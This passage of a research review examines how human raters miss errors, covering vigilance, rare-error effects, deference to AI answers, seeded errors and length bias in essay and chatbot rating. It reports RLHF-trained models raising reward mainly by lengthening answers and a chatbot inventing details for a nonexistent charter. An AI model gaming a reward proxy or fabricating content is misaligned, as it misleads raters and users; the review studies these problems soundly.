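Recalls fell in the same way whether readers went through a batch forwards or backwards, so the order of the cases doesn't explain the pattern. The pattern also held among sessions of every length, so it doesn't come from faster or more confident readers choosing longer sessions.

This analysis is the best evidence against a large vigilance decrement in skilled work, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by an estimated factor of 0.998 with each additional five cases (margin of error 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that range compounds to between a fall of about 21% and a rise of about 3% in the odds of detection.

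A shift in criterion would produce a fall within that range. If a reader catches 80% of cancers at the start, and false alarms then drop from 4.7% to 3.5% while d' stays the same, detection would fall to about 76%. A similar shift may have occurred in a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, in which false recalls fell by 19% over the first 100 cases and detected cancers fell by 5%. The study could not rule out that radiologists had put difficult cases aside for later.

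Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour a shift in criterion as the explanation for both countries' results. They suggest that English readers recall so many women with minimal signs of disease that they miss few additional cancers when they become stricter. The same shift could do more harm in a rating project. If a subtle error raises only a faint suspicion, raters who become stricter will stop flagging it.

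Other studies of people at work have also found little or no decline in detection. Sixteen radar operators showed no decline when researchers mixed simulated signals into live air traffic. Baggage screeners at one airport who worked for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them, caught as many simulated threats as colleagues who worked for 20 minutes. Detection did decline when bags came through quickly.

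The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and argues that researchers create the vigilance decrement by setting dull tasks. That is hard to reconcile with the wartime radar reports, but real tasks often lack the features that make Mackworth's so difficult. A mammogram or a chatbot's answer stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it. Screening readers are also specialists whose programme audits their results. A crowdworker with a countdown timer and no feedback has less protection against declining vigilance, and no comparable study has followed such workers.

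### Do evaluators of chatbots drift?

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues report a decline of this kind in *Plausibility as Failure*, posted in December 2025. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds. They conclude that as tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features, such as length and the number of references, and let well-written errors pass.

In the study, Google's Gemini was asked about changes in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. It correctly answered that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators objected. One evaluator also marked down a clear and complete answer for being too brief. All three were academics who knew the purpose of the study.

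The conclusion that this behaviour grew over time is much weaker, because almost everything changed between rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10, about real events | 7, about everyday problems | 6, with false premises |
| What evaluators filled in | Scores on named criteria | Scores in reply to questions | Yes-or-no error report |
| Answers per evaluator | 40 | 28 | 24 |

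A rise in missed errors could come from the harder prompts, the different form or the evaluators' experience. Time on task is an unlikely cause, since the rounds took place in separate months and each was shorter than the last. Oliveira and colleagues do not report how long people worked at a stretch or how performance changed within a round. Both the evaluators and the analysts who studied their answers said the work was overwhelming, but this could be due to the difficulty of individual answers rather than long hours.

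Some of the apparent drift may come from how the team analysed the data. Because of a mistake in pasting citations, the team dropped judgements about sources from the first round, so it was unlikely to find as much reliance on references there as in the second. It also looked only at selected cases in the first round but at every case in the second, which gave it more chances to notice lapses in the second.

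The study usefully describes how a well-presented answer can mislead careful people. To find out whether they get worse with time, researchers would need to use the same form throughout, shuffle the answers so each appears early for some raters and late for others, and compare detection and false alarms by position.

### Breaks and limits on session length

Organizations limited continuous viewing long before there was good evidence from real workplaces. British guidance for laboratories that examine cervical smears calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules for airport baggage screening limit continuous viewing to about 20 minutes. Both limits reflect the findings of laboratory experiments.

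Those findings do support breaks. Mackworth's observers kept up their initial performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Most later experiments have found that shorter pauses help too, whether the experimenter or the participant chooses when to take them, but some have found no benefit.

In breast screening, by contrast, readers recalled more women again after a break of 20 minutes or more, and more still after a night away. Detection did not measurably improve, so the extra recalls were nearly all false alarms. In 2016, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggested that batches of up to 60 cases were likely to be beneficial. By 2024, they recommended several sessions of up to 200 cases in a row for readers who wanted them, with few interruptions and with breaks when the readers chose.

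A developer looking for errors in AI answers might prefer extra false alarms to missed errors. If a break makes raters more suspicious, the extra false alarms require some rechecking, while a missed error may end up in a model's training data. But nobody has shown that breaks improve the detection of subtle errors in such work.

Letting raters decide when to rest also works better for salaried staff than for people paid by the task, who lose income whenever they stop and may keep working well past the point when they would otherwise rest. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether their four-hour limit for contractors made any difference.

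The most relevant figure for a session cap is two hours, from the TOEFL study, though that study involved a different kind of judgement and compared only four schedules. A project could find its own limit by adding answers that contain known errors to its queue at random, as the TOEFL scorers' employer did with pre-scored recordings, and checking whether raters miss more of those errors late in a session.

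## When most answers are right: rare errors and deference

Raters miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even at the start of a session. When nearly every answer is right, raters get used to approving. Raters who know that a model is usually right also have a reason to trust its answer over their own doubts.

### Searching for something rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in pictures of overlapping, see-through objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They had got used to answering "no" and gave up sooner than it usually took to find a tool.

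Experts miss rare things too. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an American screening practice, where cancer is very rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

People can also miss a rare kind of target while finding common ones. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screen airport baggage. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognize for other reasons. Still, a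 rater who finds wrong dates every day could easily overlook an invented reference that turns up once a month.

Most researchers attribute the misses mainly to a shift in criterion, meaning that people become more reluctant to report a target. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, cite a 2007 experiment by Wolfe's group with simulated baggage X-rays. Misses rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because of this reluctance. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, adds that people stop searching sooner. A rater might look up two claims instead of five, for example.

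There are other explanations. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people often miss rare targets because they respond too quickly, and can fix the mistake if given the chance. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that this chance does not help in harder searches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

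### The criterion that minimizes mistakes

A shift in criterion can be a sensible response to rare errors. Suppose a share p of the answers is wrong, and a rater wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The rater should flag an answer whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right, given how suspicious it seems. If suspicion follows two normal curves with the same spread, the best criterion is

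c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d'

where c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves. The detection rate H and the false-alarm rate F are then

H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a point. For a rater with a d' of 1.5, the formulas give these results.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Best criterion (c) | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Mistakes per 1,000 answers | Mistakes if the rater approves everything |
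|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 77% | 23% | 227 | 500 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 43% | 5% | 151 | 200 |
| 10% | 1.46 | 24% | 1% | 88 | 100 |
| 2% | 2.59 | 3% | 0.04% | 19.8 | 20 |

When one answer in fifty is wrong, the rater who makes the fewest mistakes catches only about 3% of the errors and does barely better than someone who approves every answer without reading it.

This criterion is best only if a missed error costs no more than a false alarm. If a missed error costs k times as much, the best criterion becomes

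c = ln((1 − p) / (k × p)) / d'

If 2% of answers are wrong and k is 10, the rater should catch 38% of the errors and flag 3.5% of the right answers. If k is 49, the criterion returns to zero and detection rises back to 77%, but in a batch of 1,000 answers the rater would then catch only 15 or 16 errors and raise about 222 false alarms. A developer may think the extra catches are worth the false alarms, but a rater who earns the same for every correct verdict has no reason to make that trade.

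Rewards can make people more willing to report rare things. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment in which unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately, but a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward.

People usually shift their criterion less than the formula's optimum. If Wolfe and colleagues' participants had a neutral criterion when half the pictures contained a tool, their 7% miss rate implies a d' of about 2.95. With that d', they would have made the fewest mistakes when one picture in a hundred contained a tool by missing 53% of the tools, but they missed 30%. This comparison is rough because some misses came from ending the search early.

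### When people flag more as targets become rarer

Some experiments have found the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. They likewise began to see neutral faces as threatening and harmless requests as unethical. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

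Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback explained the difference. They analysed results from 51 people who judged two series of 600 dots. Half of the first 200 dots in each series came from the blue end of the range, but only a tenth of the rest did. As blue dots became rarer, people grew more reluctant to call a dot blue if they were told after each one whether they were right, and more willing if they got no feedback. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed.

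Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and try to make up for it, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms. The reluctance can last after the feedback ends. In a second experiment, with shapes instead of colours, people who had feedback in the first series stayed reluctant in the second.

Raters seldom find out whether their verdicts were right, but this lack of feedback alone probably doesn't lead them to flag more as errors become rarer. In one of the letter-search experiments described below, people found a target more often when it became more common, even without feedback. People also didn't have to search for the dots, as they do for most subtle errors. A rater who widens their idea of an error may start to flag clumsy wording and still miss a false claim they never looked up.

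### Raters who know the model is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how well people judge a model that they know is right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions: two about law, one about medicine and one about the grammar of Lojban. They guessed, questioned a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They spent about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. The model's answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

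Questioning the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time. Each person had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) ended up with the right answer to it. These figures imply that people rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, which gives a d' of about 0.6. With the best criterion, according to the formula, they would flag just 6% of the wrong answers. They could therefore have raised their scores by deferring more, but they would have caught fewer errors.

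Even the 38% overstates how well participants detected the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the researchers the wrong one beforehand. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Those methods would work less well on a model that is consistently wrong.

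Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. The probabilities they gave for their answers were less accurate overall, probably because they trusted the model less, even though it was mostly correct.

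The researchers also told half of the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus, which made no significant difference. Participants would earn the bonus if an AI imitating their way of questioning the model scored at least ten percentage points higher on other questions, but none did. Because the bonus did not depend on participants' own accuracy, the result is weak evidence about the effect of paying raters to be right.

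Participants in the second experiment had more time, better pay and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered up to 48 questions on similar subjects for $17.50 each. They rated their confidence in each option, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

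The list of suggested points did not help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

People were more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. The same happened among the 39 freelancers in a second wave, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. If people had weighed reliable evidence fairly, research should on average have lowered their confidence in the wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in an answer. A rater who confirms four background facts in a medical answer may feel surer of its diagnosis, even if none of those facts bears on the diagnosis.

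Confirmation bias would produce this result, but the experiment does not prove that it was the cause. The questions GPT-4 got wrong may also have been ones on which online sources mislead a non-expert. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was too small, and recruited too differently, to show how people would have done without seeing the model's answer. The experiment does show that 20 minutes of paid research often fails to correct a plausible wrong answer.

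In earlier, more encouraging work, Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with a chatbot answered hard questions better than either the people or the chatbot did alone. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed that data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded by answering what they already knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. That strategy will catch fewer errors as models come to know more than their raters.

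### Teachers checking marks from an AI or a colleague

People may also defer to an AI when they can easily see the evidence against it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to each review one piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The work had five parts, each labelled correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts, for which 5 was too harsh and 8 was fair, while others saw work with only one, for which 5 was too lenient and 2 was fair. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an algorithm.

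When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.39 points away from the fair one, compared with 1.59 points for teachers who thought it came from an algorithm. The difference is 0.20 points, or about 14% of the 1.39-point gap. After statistical adjustment, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

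A teacher who left the proposed mark unchanged would have been three points off, so teachers on average corrected only about half the error, even when they thought a colleague had made it. Reluctance to overrule an existing mark seems to matter more here than trust in AI. Some teachers may also have disagreed that every part deserved equal weight.

Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the AI effect to teachers' views of the algorithm's ability and responsibility. This explanation is less certain than the main result because teachers gave these views after marking and may have been justifying what they had just done. They also rated the algorithm less favourably than the colleague on average, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they deferred to it because they thought it was more able.

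A mark that is too harsh treats good work as flawed, so the extra deference resembles accepting an AI critic's false alarm. The experiment found no evidence that people are more likely to overlook real mistakes because an AI overlooked them first. But each teacher judged only one piece of work, so the experiment can't show how teachers would treat an AI after seeing it get hundreds of marks right.

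### Adding known errors to the queue

If raters miss errors because errors are rare, a project could make them more common by adding answers with planted errors. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection software, which adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners when they have spotted a fake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from making threats seem more common.

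Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in a 2007 laboratory study, but only one improved the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. For this remedy, people searched 1,000 simulated bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags held a weapon. Among these bags, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 bags with feedback, and half of the bags in each block held a weapon. The miss rate for the rare weapons fell to the same level as for the common ones, but false alarms also rose, so d' stayed about the same. Chen and Howe report that later studies of baggage screeners and of people who examine cervical smears found gains in d' as well, but that the effect of a block fades within a few dozen images.

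Chen and Howe tested whether seeding, which adds images with known targets, could replace a second reader in breast screening. Volunteers looked for faint blurred discs that imitated tumours. In one condition, two people examined every image, and 4% of the images contained a target. In the other, one person examined each image, and seeding raised the rate to 44%. Seeding increased both detection and false alarms, without convincing evidence of a higher d'. Only 13 people served as first readers in both conditions, so the study could have missed a modest gain. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

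That result is less discouraging for AI rating, where a developer may accept extra false alarms to catch more errors.

A bigger problem is that seeded errors may help raters find only similar errors. Becker and colleagues had students search groups of letters for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of displays. The researchers then added 50 displays with a known target. When all the added displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. In another experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the added displays.

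Feedback may somewhat broaden the benefit of seeding. In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, one letter appeared in 80% of the added displays and the other in 20%. Overall detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. Detection improved for both letters with feedback, but only for the more common one without it. They therefore recommend telling people immediately when they have missed a known target.

A project that seeds only wrong dates may train its raters to look for wrong dates. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* likewise concludes that adding unimportant targets is a poor way to help people find the important ones. Seeded errors should be as varied as natural ones, including omissions and faulty steps, but a project can't deliberately seed kinds of errors that no one has noticed yet.

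Seeding also takes raters' time. If 2% of real answers are wrong, raising the rate to 10% takes about 9 seeded answers for every 100 real ones. Reaching 20% takes about 23, and reaching 50% takes 96, which nearly doubles the work. If the rater in the earlier table adjusted fully to these new rates, detection would rise from 3% to 24%, 43% and 77%, respectively, and the share of right answers flagged would rise to 1%, 5% and 23%. Real raters would probably gain less, because their criterion would have shifted less to begin with.

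## Length and other surface features: evidence from essay grading

Raters who don't verify an answer have to base their verdict on something else. Researchers have studied this longest in essay grading, where a rater reads a page or two for a few minutes and gives it a score. They have known since the 1960s that simple counts, such as the number of words, predict that score fairly well, but they still disagree about why.

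### Readers who disagreed and a computer that counted

Graders without shared standards agree little. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade the same 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. Ninety-four percent of the papers received at least seven different grades out of the nine possible, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31.

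Les Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* describes how testing organizations later got graders to agree by setting a single topic, giving graders a common scale and sharply cutting the time students had to write. Graders can also agree by responding to the same surface feature, so more agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

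Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in 1964. He wanted to know whether a computer could predict graders' scores, and he published early results in 1966. Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* distinguishes the qualities a grader cares about, such as apt word choice, from the "proxes" a computer can count in their place, such as the share of uncommon words.

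His program measured 30 of these proxies in 272 school essays, each of which at least four teachers had graded. Page then used multiple regression, which finds the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the teachers' scores:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁ × (number of words) + b₂ × (number of commas) + … + b₃₀ × (variation in word length)

| Proxy | Correlation with teachers' scores | Weight in the regression |
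|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Common words | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| Commas | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Length of essay in words | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 | −0.13 |

An essay one standard deviation longer than another but equal on the other 29 proxies had a predicted score 0.32 standard deviations higher. This was the largest weight of any proxy, although four others correlated more strongly with the scores. Three of those four measure word choice and overlap heavily, so the regression divided the weight among them.

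Together, the proxies correlated 0.71 with the teachers' scores and so explained about half of the variation in them. Page then calculated weights from 138 essays and used them to grade 138 others. Under the heading "Which one is the computer?", he printed the correlations among the four teachers and the computer, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.61.

In another set of essays, the same 30 proxies predicted ratings of creativity (0.71) about as well as ratings of spelling and grammar (0.69). Creative pupils may use longer and more varied words, or teachers who liked an essay may have given it higher marks on everything. Page's method can't distinguish these explanations, because it shows that the proxies predict scores but doesn't show what the teachers noticed.

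### The dispute over the SAT essay

In March 2005 the SAT, an American university entrance test, added a 25-minute essay, which two graders each scored from 1 to 6. *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (Winerip, 2005) reports that Perelman, then a director of undergraduate writing at MIT, counted the words in sample essays published by the College Board, which owns the test: 15 in a book for schools, 23 on a website and 16 in the training material for graders. Perelman said that someone who graded them by length without reading them would be "right over 90 percent of the time". Winerip held up an essay too far away for Perelman to read, and Perelman guessed its score correctly.

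In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, the College Board researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw replied with a much larger sample of 2,820 essays from the first three test dates. They found a correlation of 0.62 between word count and score, so length explained 39% of the variation in scores, though one essay of only 220 words scored 11.

Perelman's choice of essays probably accounts for much of the difference. He used samples that test makers had picked to illustrate each score clearly, and these ranged from about 100 words for the lowest score to about 400 for the highest. Most real essays fall between these extremes, where length predicts the score less well.

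The claim also depends on what counts as "right". In Kobrin and colleagues' data, predictions from word count had a typical error of 1.36 points on the 12-point total, compared with 1.7 points for giving every essay the average score. If the errors follow a normal curve, a guess based on length would fall within one point of the two graders' average, on the 1-to-6 scale, about 86% of the time. Giving every essay the average score would already do so about 76% of the time.

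Milo Beckman, a 14-year-old student, collected 115 samples by asking schoolmates how many lines they had written in their SAT essays and what they had scored. UPI (2010) quotes him as saying that the odds of such a strong link between length and score arising by chance were 10 to the power of −18. By the usual test, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, only slightly higher than the College Board's figure.

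Kobrin and colleagues also found that essays reaching a second page scored higher than those that didn't, by 7.4 to 5.3. At equal word counts, the gap shrank to 7.2 versus 6.5. Graders may have responded to how full the pages looked, but some of the remaining gap may reflect differences in length that the word counts missed. Temporary staff counted the words, and two people counting the same essay came within two words of each other only 77% of the time.

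### A few minutes per essay

Winerip reports that SAT graders were told to read each essay once and spend two to three minutes on it. An opinion piece in Education Week (2014) gives a target of about 15 essays an hour, or four minutes each. The average essay in Kobrin and colleagues' sample had 290 words, which takes just over a minute to read. Graders therefore had time to read to the end, unlike many of the hurried raters in earlier sections, but little time to reconsider.

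Gardiner (2004), in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments*, reports that critics of this kind of scoring say graders read hastily and let their first impression determine the score. A rater who judged an AI's answer this way would tend to miss an error near the end.

In the Los Angeles Times' *How I Gamed the SAT*, the editorial writer Karin Klein describes training as a grader. To qualify, she had to come within one point of the official score on 90% of the practice essays in a set, and match it exactly on half. She couldn't easily tell a 4 from a 5 or a 6, so she gave many of the better essays a 5, which was never more than a point off and so counted toward the 90%.

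The official guide also instructed these graders to ignore factual mistakes: "You are scoring the writing, and not the correctness of facts." One sample essay with a perfect 6 said that the American Civil War began with two shots at Fort Sumter in late 1862. It began there in April 1861, with a bombardment of some 4,000 shells. A grader who noticed this and still gave the essay a 6 was following the instructions. SAT scores therefore can't show how often graders miss errors, though they are good evidence of what people go by when they judge writing quickly.

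### Automated graders and nonsense essays

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL, built a program called e-rater to score essays. In *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, Burstein and Chodorow explain that they left out direct measures of length because the scoring guide does not list length as a criterion. But in *Beyond Essay Length*, Chodorow and Burstein (2004) found that the 1999 version of e-rater added little to what length alone predicted about human scores. Length still influenced the program's scores, probably because longer essays contain more of many other things a program can count.

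A formula that used only an essay's word count and the square of that count explained 53% of the variation in human scores. The square allows extra words to matter less as an essay gets longer. A 2001 version of e-rater took more account of topic and vocabulary, and it did significantly better than its predecessor. Because it was designed to predict human scores, this improvement suggests that graders were also responding to topic and vocabulary, or to something closely related. Barkaoui and Woodworth add that Chodorow and Burstein found that graders also responded to qualities of writing that the program did not capture.

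Chodorow and Burstein also compared essays by native speakers of Spanish, Arabic and Japanese. Scores from human graders and from the 2001 program differed between these groups in the same pattern, even after adjustment for length, so length can't fully explain the differences.

A program can also rely less on length without becoming less consistent. In *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, Attali (2007) gave e-rater's features equal weights instead of weights fitted to human scores. The new scores were just as reliable but correlated significantly less with length.

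Writers who know what a grading program counts can use that knowledge to inflate their scores. In a study published in 2001, ETS invited experts to try to fool its grading program, e-rater, and one earned a top score by repeating the same text 37 times. In 2014 Perelman and a group of students built the Babel generator, which produces long, grammatical nonsense full of rare words. A commercial grading program gave 5.4 out of 6 to one of its essays, on privacy, which began, "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent."

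These tricks are weak evidence about human graders, who would notice that the text made no sense. *Retired MIT writing professor questions value of SAT writing test*, a blog post by the grading-software company Crowdmark, reports that computers helped to score the SAT. But a special report in Education Week (2014) states that the College Board had not adopted automated scoring for the test. Babel does show that a proxy can work well on ordinary essays and fail once someone writes to maximize it, because the proxy then no longer correlates with the quality it stood for.

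### Do graders reward length, or do better writers write more?

Fluent writers produce more words in a fixed time and usually write better essays. Developing an argument also takes space. Length and score would therefore be correlated even if graders ignored length.

Graders who give no credit for length could still produce the SAT correlation of 0.62 between length and score. Suppose they judge only quality, their scores correlate 0.80 with true quality, and quality correlates 0.78 with length. If length and score have no other connection, they will correlate at 0.80 × 0.78, or 0.62.

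Powers (2005), in *Wordiness*, reviews research on length and suggests ways to separate these explanations. Researchers can measure writers' ability independently and then see whether length still predicts the score. With L for length, S for score and Q for ability, the partial correlation is

r(LS, given Q) = [r(LS) − r(LQ) × r(SQ)] / √[(1 − r(LQ)²) × (1 − r(SQ)²)]

If ability means the quality of writing in the example above, this comes to zero.

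Longer essays tended to score higher even among students of similar estimated proficiency in a study by Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* They analysed 2,389 essays that German and Swiss students had written in English in 30 minutes, with scores from ETS graders. They estimated each student's proficiency from school grades, reading and listening tests, and confidence in writing English. Proficiency correlated only 0.36 with length. Proficiency and background factors such as gender explained 38% of the variation in scores, and adding length raised this to 62%. These figures imply a partial correlation of about 0.62 between length and score, controlling for proficiency and background.

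This suggests that graders reward length for its own sake, but does not prove it. None of the proficiency measures was a writing test, so length may partly reflect writing skill that they did not capture.

Kobrin and colleagues proposed testing the effect of length directly by comparing essays that have the same topic and examples and differ only in length. Such essays are hard to write, because the extra words must either add content, which deserves credit, or pad the essay. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) study such padding, which they call shell language, in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*. Klein admired one student's line that secrecy "has its own time and place in our vast world", until she realized the student could have prepared it in advance for any topic.

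Fleckenstein and colleagues chose real essays so that length and expert score were unrelated. Each of 84 trainee teachers rated nine essays, covering every combination of short, medium and long with expert scores of 2, 3 and 4. The trainees gave the short essays an average score of 3.11 and the long ones 2.70. The gap was widest among the weakest essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49.

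The trainees may have been biased against long essays, or the experts may have been biased in favour of them. In the second case, a long essay that the experts gave a 3 would be worse than a short one with the same score, and an unbiased reader would prefer the short one. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that beginners were less biased than trained graders, but their experiment can't rule it out. They also cite two earlier studies in which teachers gave longer texts higher grades.

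A further approach is to look at essays whose authors had more time. Perelman combined results from several sources:

| Time allowed for writing | Variation in scores that length explains |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40% to 60% |
| 1 hour | about 20% |
| 72 hours | 10% or less |
| No time limit, maximum of 1,250 words | 1.7% |

The link between essay length and score weakens when students have more time, which suggests that much of it comes from how quickly students can write. If graders simply liked long essays, the link should persist. However, the tests also differed in their students, topics and graders. Coursework also usually has a target length, and when essays are all about the same length, length can explain little of the difference in their scores.

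### Length in ratings of AI answers

A longer timed essay suggests a more fluent writer, but a longer answer from a language model doesn't suggest greater fluency, because a model can write 600 words almost as easily as 200. The longer answer may still be more complete, so when raters prefer it, it is hard to tell, as with essays, whether they are responding to its length or its completeness.

The best-known early study is *A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Prasann Singhal and colleagues. They used RLHF to train small models on three preference datasets and found that the models' rewards rose largely because their answers got longer. When they replaced the reward model with a simple reward for length, they still got most of the measured improvement over the starting models. They attributed the length effect mainly to the reward models, which were easily influenced by the link between length and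 preference in their training data.

This is only partly evidence about raters, since just one of the three datasets came from people hired to compare answers. A language model also judged how much the trained models had improved, and such judges may favour long answers.

Yann Dubois and colleagues (2024) found that length strongly affected results in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. They asked one model to answer either concisely or at length, and its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. After they adjusted statistically for length, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. This test comes closer than the essay studies to changing length alone, although the longer answers may also have contained more information.

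On Chatbot Arena, people do the judging. In August 2024 Tianle Li and colleagues, who worked on the site, added style to the formula that turns votes into a ranking:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + g × (difference in length) + (terms for headings, lists and bold text)

They estimated g at about 0.25 per standard deviation of difference in length, at least eight times the estimate for any formatting feature. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the votes. Adjusting the ranking lowered some models, such as GPT-4o mini, and raised others, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The site made the adjusted ranking its default in 2025.

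The adjustment has the same weakness as the essay regressions. If voters prefer longer answers because they are more complete, the adjustment removes credit that the model deserves. It also can't show whether voters noticed errors, because the votes come without gold labels.

Researchers have also tried to remove the effect of length from the reward model itself. In *ODIN* (2024), Lichang Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to give each answer two scores, one tied to length and one as unrelated to it as possible, and used only the second to train the language model. Developers publish little about which of these methods they use on their own rating data, so it is unclear how common they are.

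### Does a longer answer hide errors?

Raters could prefer long answers and still catch the errors in them. The earlier lookup model predicts that raters with a fixed time limit will miss more errors in longer answers. But a very short answer may contain too little reasoning to check.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested this by paying 24 professionals $70 an hour to judge answers from GPT-5 to questions from a standard test of critical thinking. Each professional judged 15 answers. In seven of them, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning, so that careful readers could catch the error without outside sources. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by length.

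| Length of answer | Wrong answers flagged (95% range) | Right answers flagged | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 29% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 19% | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 21% | 0.3 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the group estimates. Participants flagged right and wrong short answers about equally often, so they did no better than chance on these. They did best with medium-length answers. Some participants wrote that the reasoning seemed fine but the conclusion didn't follow from it, yet overall they tended to accept the conclusion.

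Friedman and colleagues suggest that a medium length may be a "sweet spot", but the evidence is thin. The three length groups had just over two wrong answers each, seven in total, so one unusually easy question could have produced the peak. The answers in each group also dealt with different questions, and even the "long" ones were shorter than many ordinary chatbot replies. Friedman and colleagues propose a follow-up that presents the same information in 50, 100 and 150 words and measures reading time, much like the experiment Kobrin and colleagues wanted for essays.

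## How the design of a rating task changes checking

To get raters to check more, a project can pay them more, give them more time, or change the task itself. A rater choosing the better of two replies can judge by length and layout, while one who has to mark every claim as supported or unsupported must at least look at each claim. But each extra demand takes time, and some introduce new errors.

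### What published projects asked raters to do

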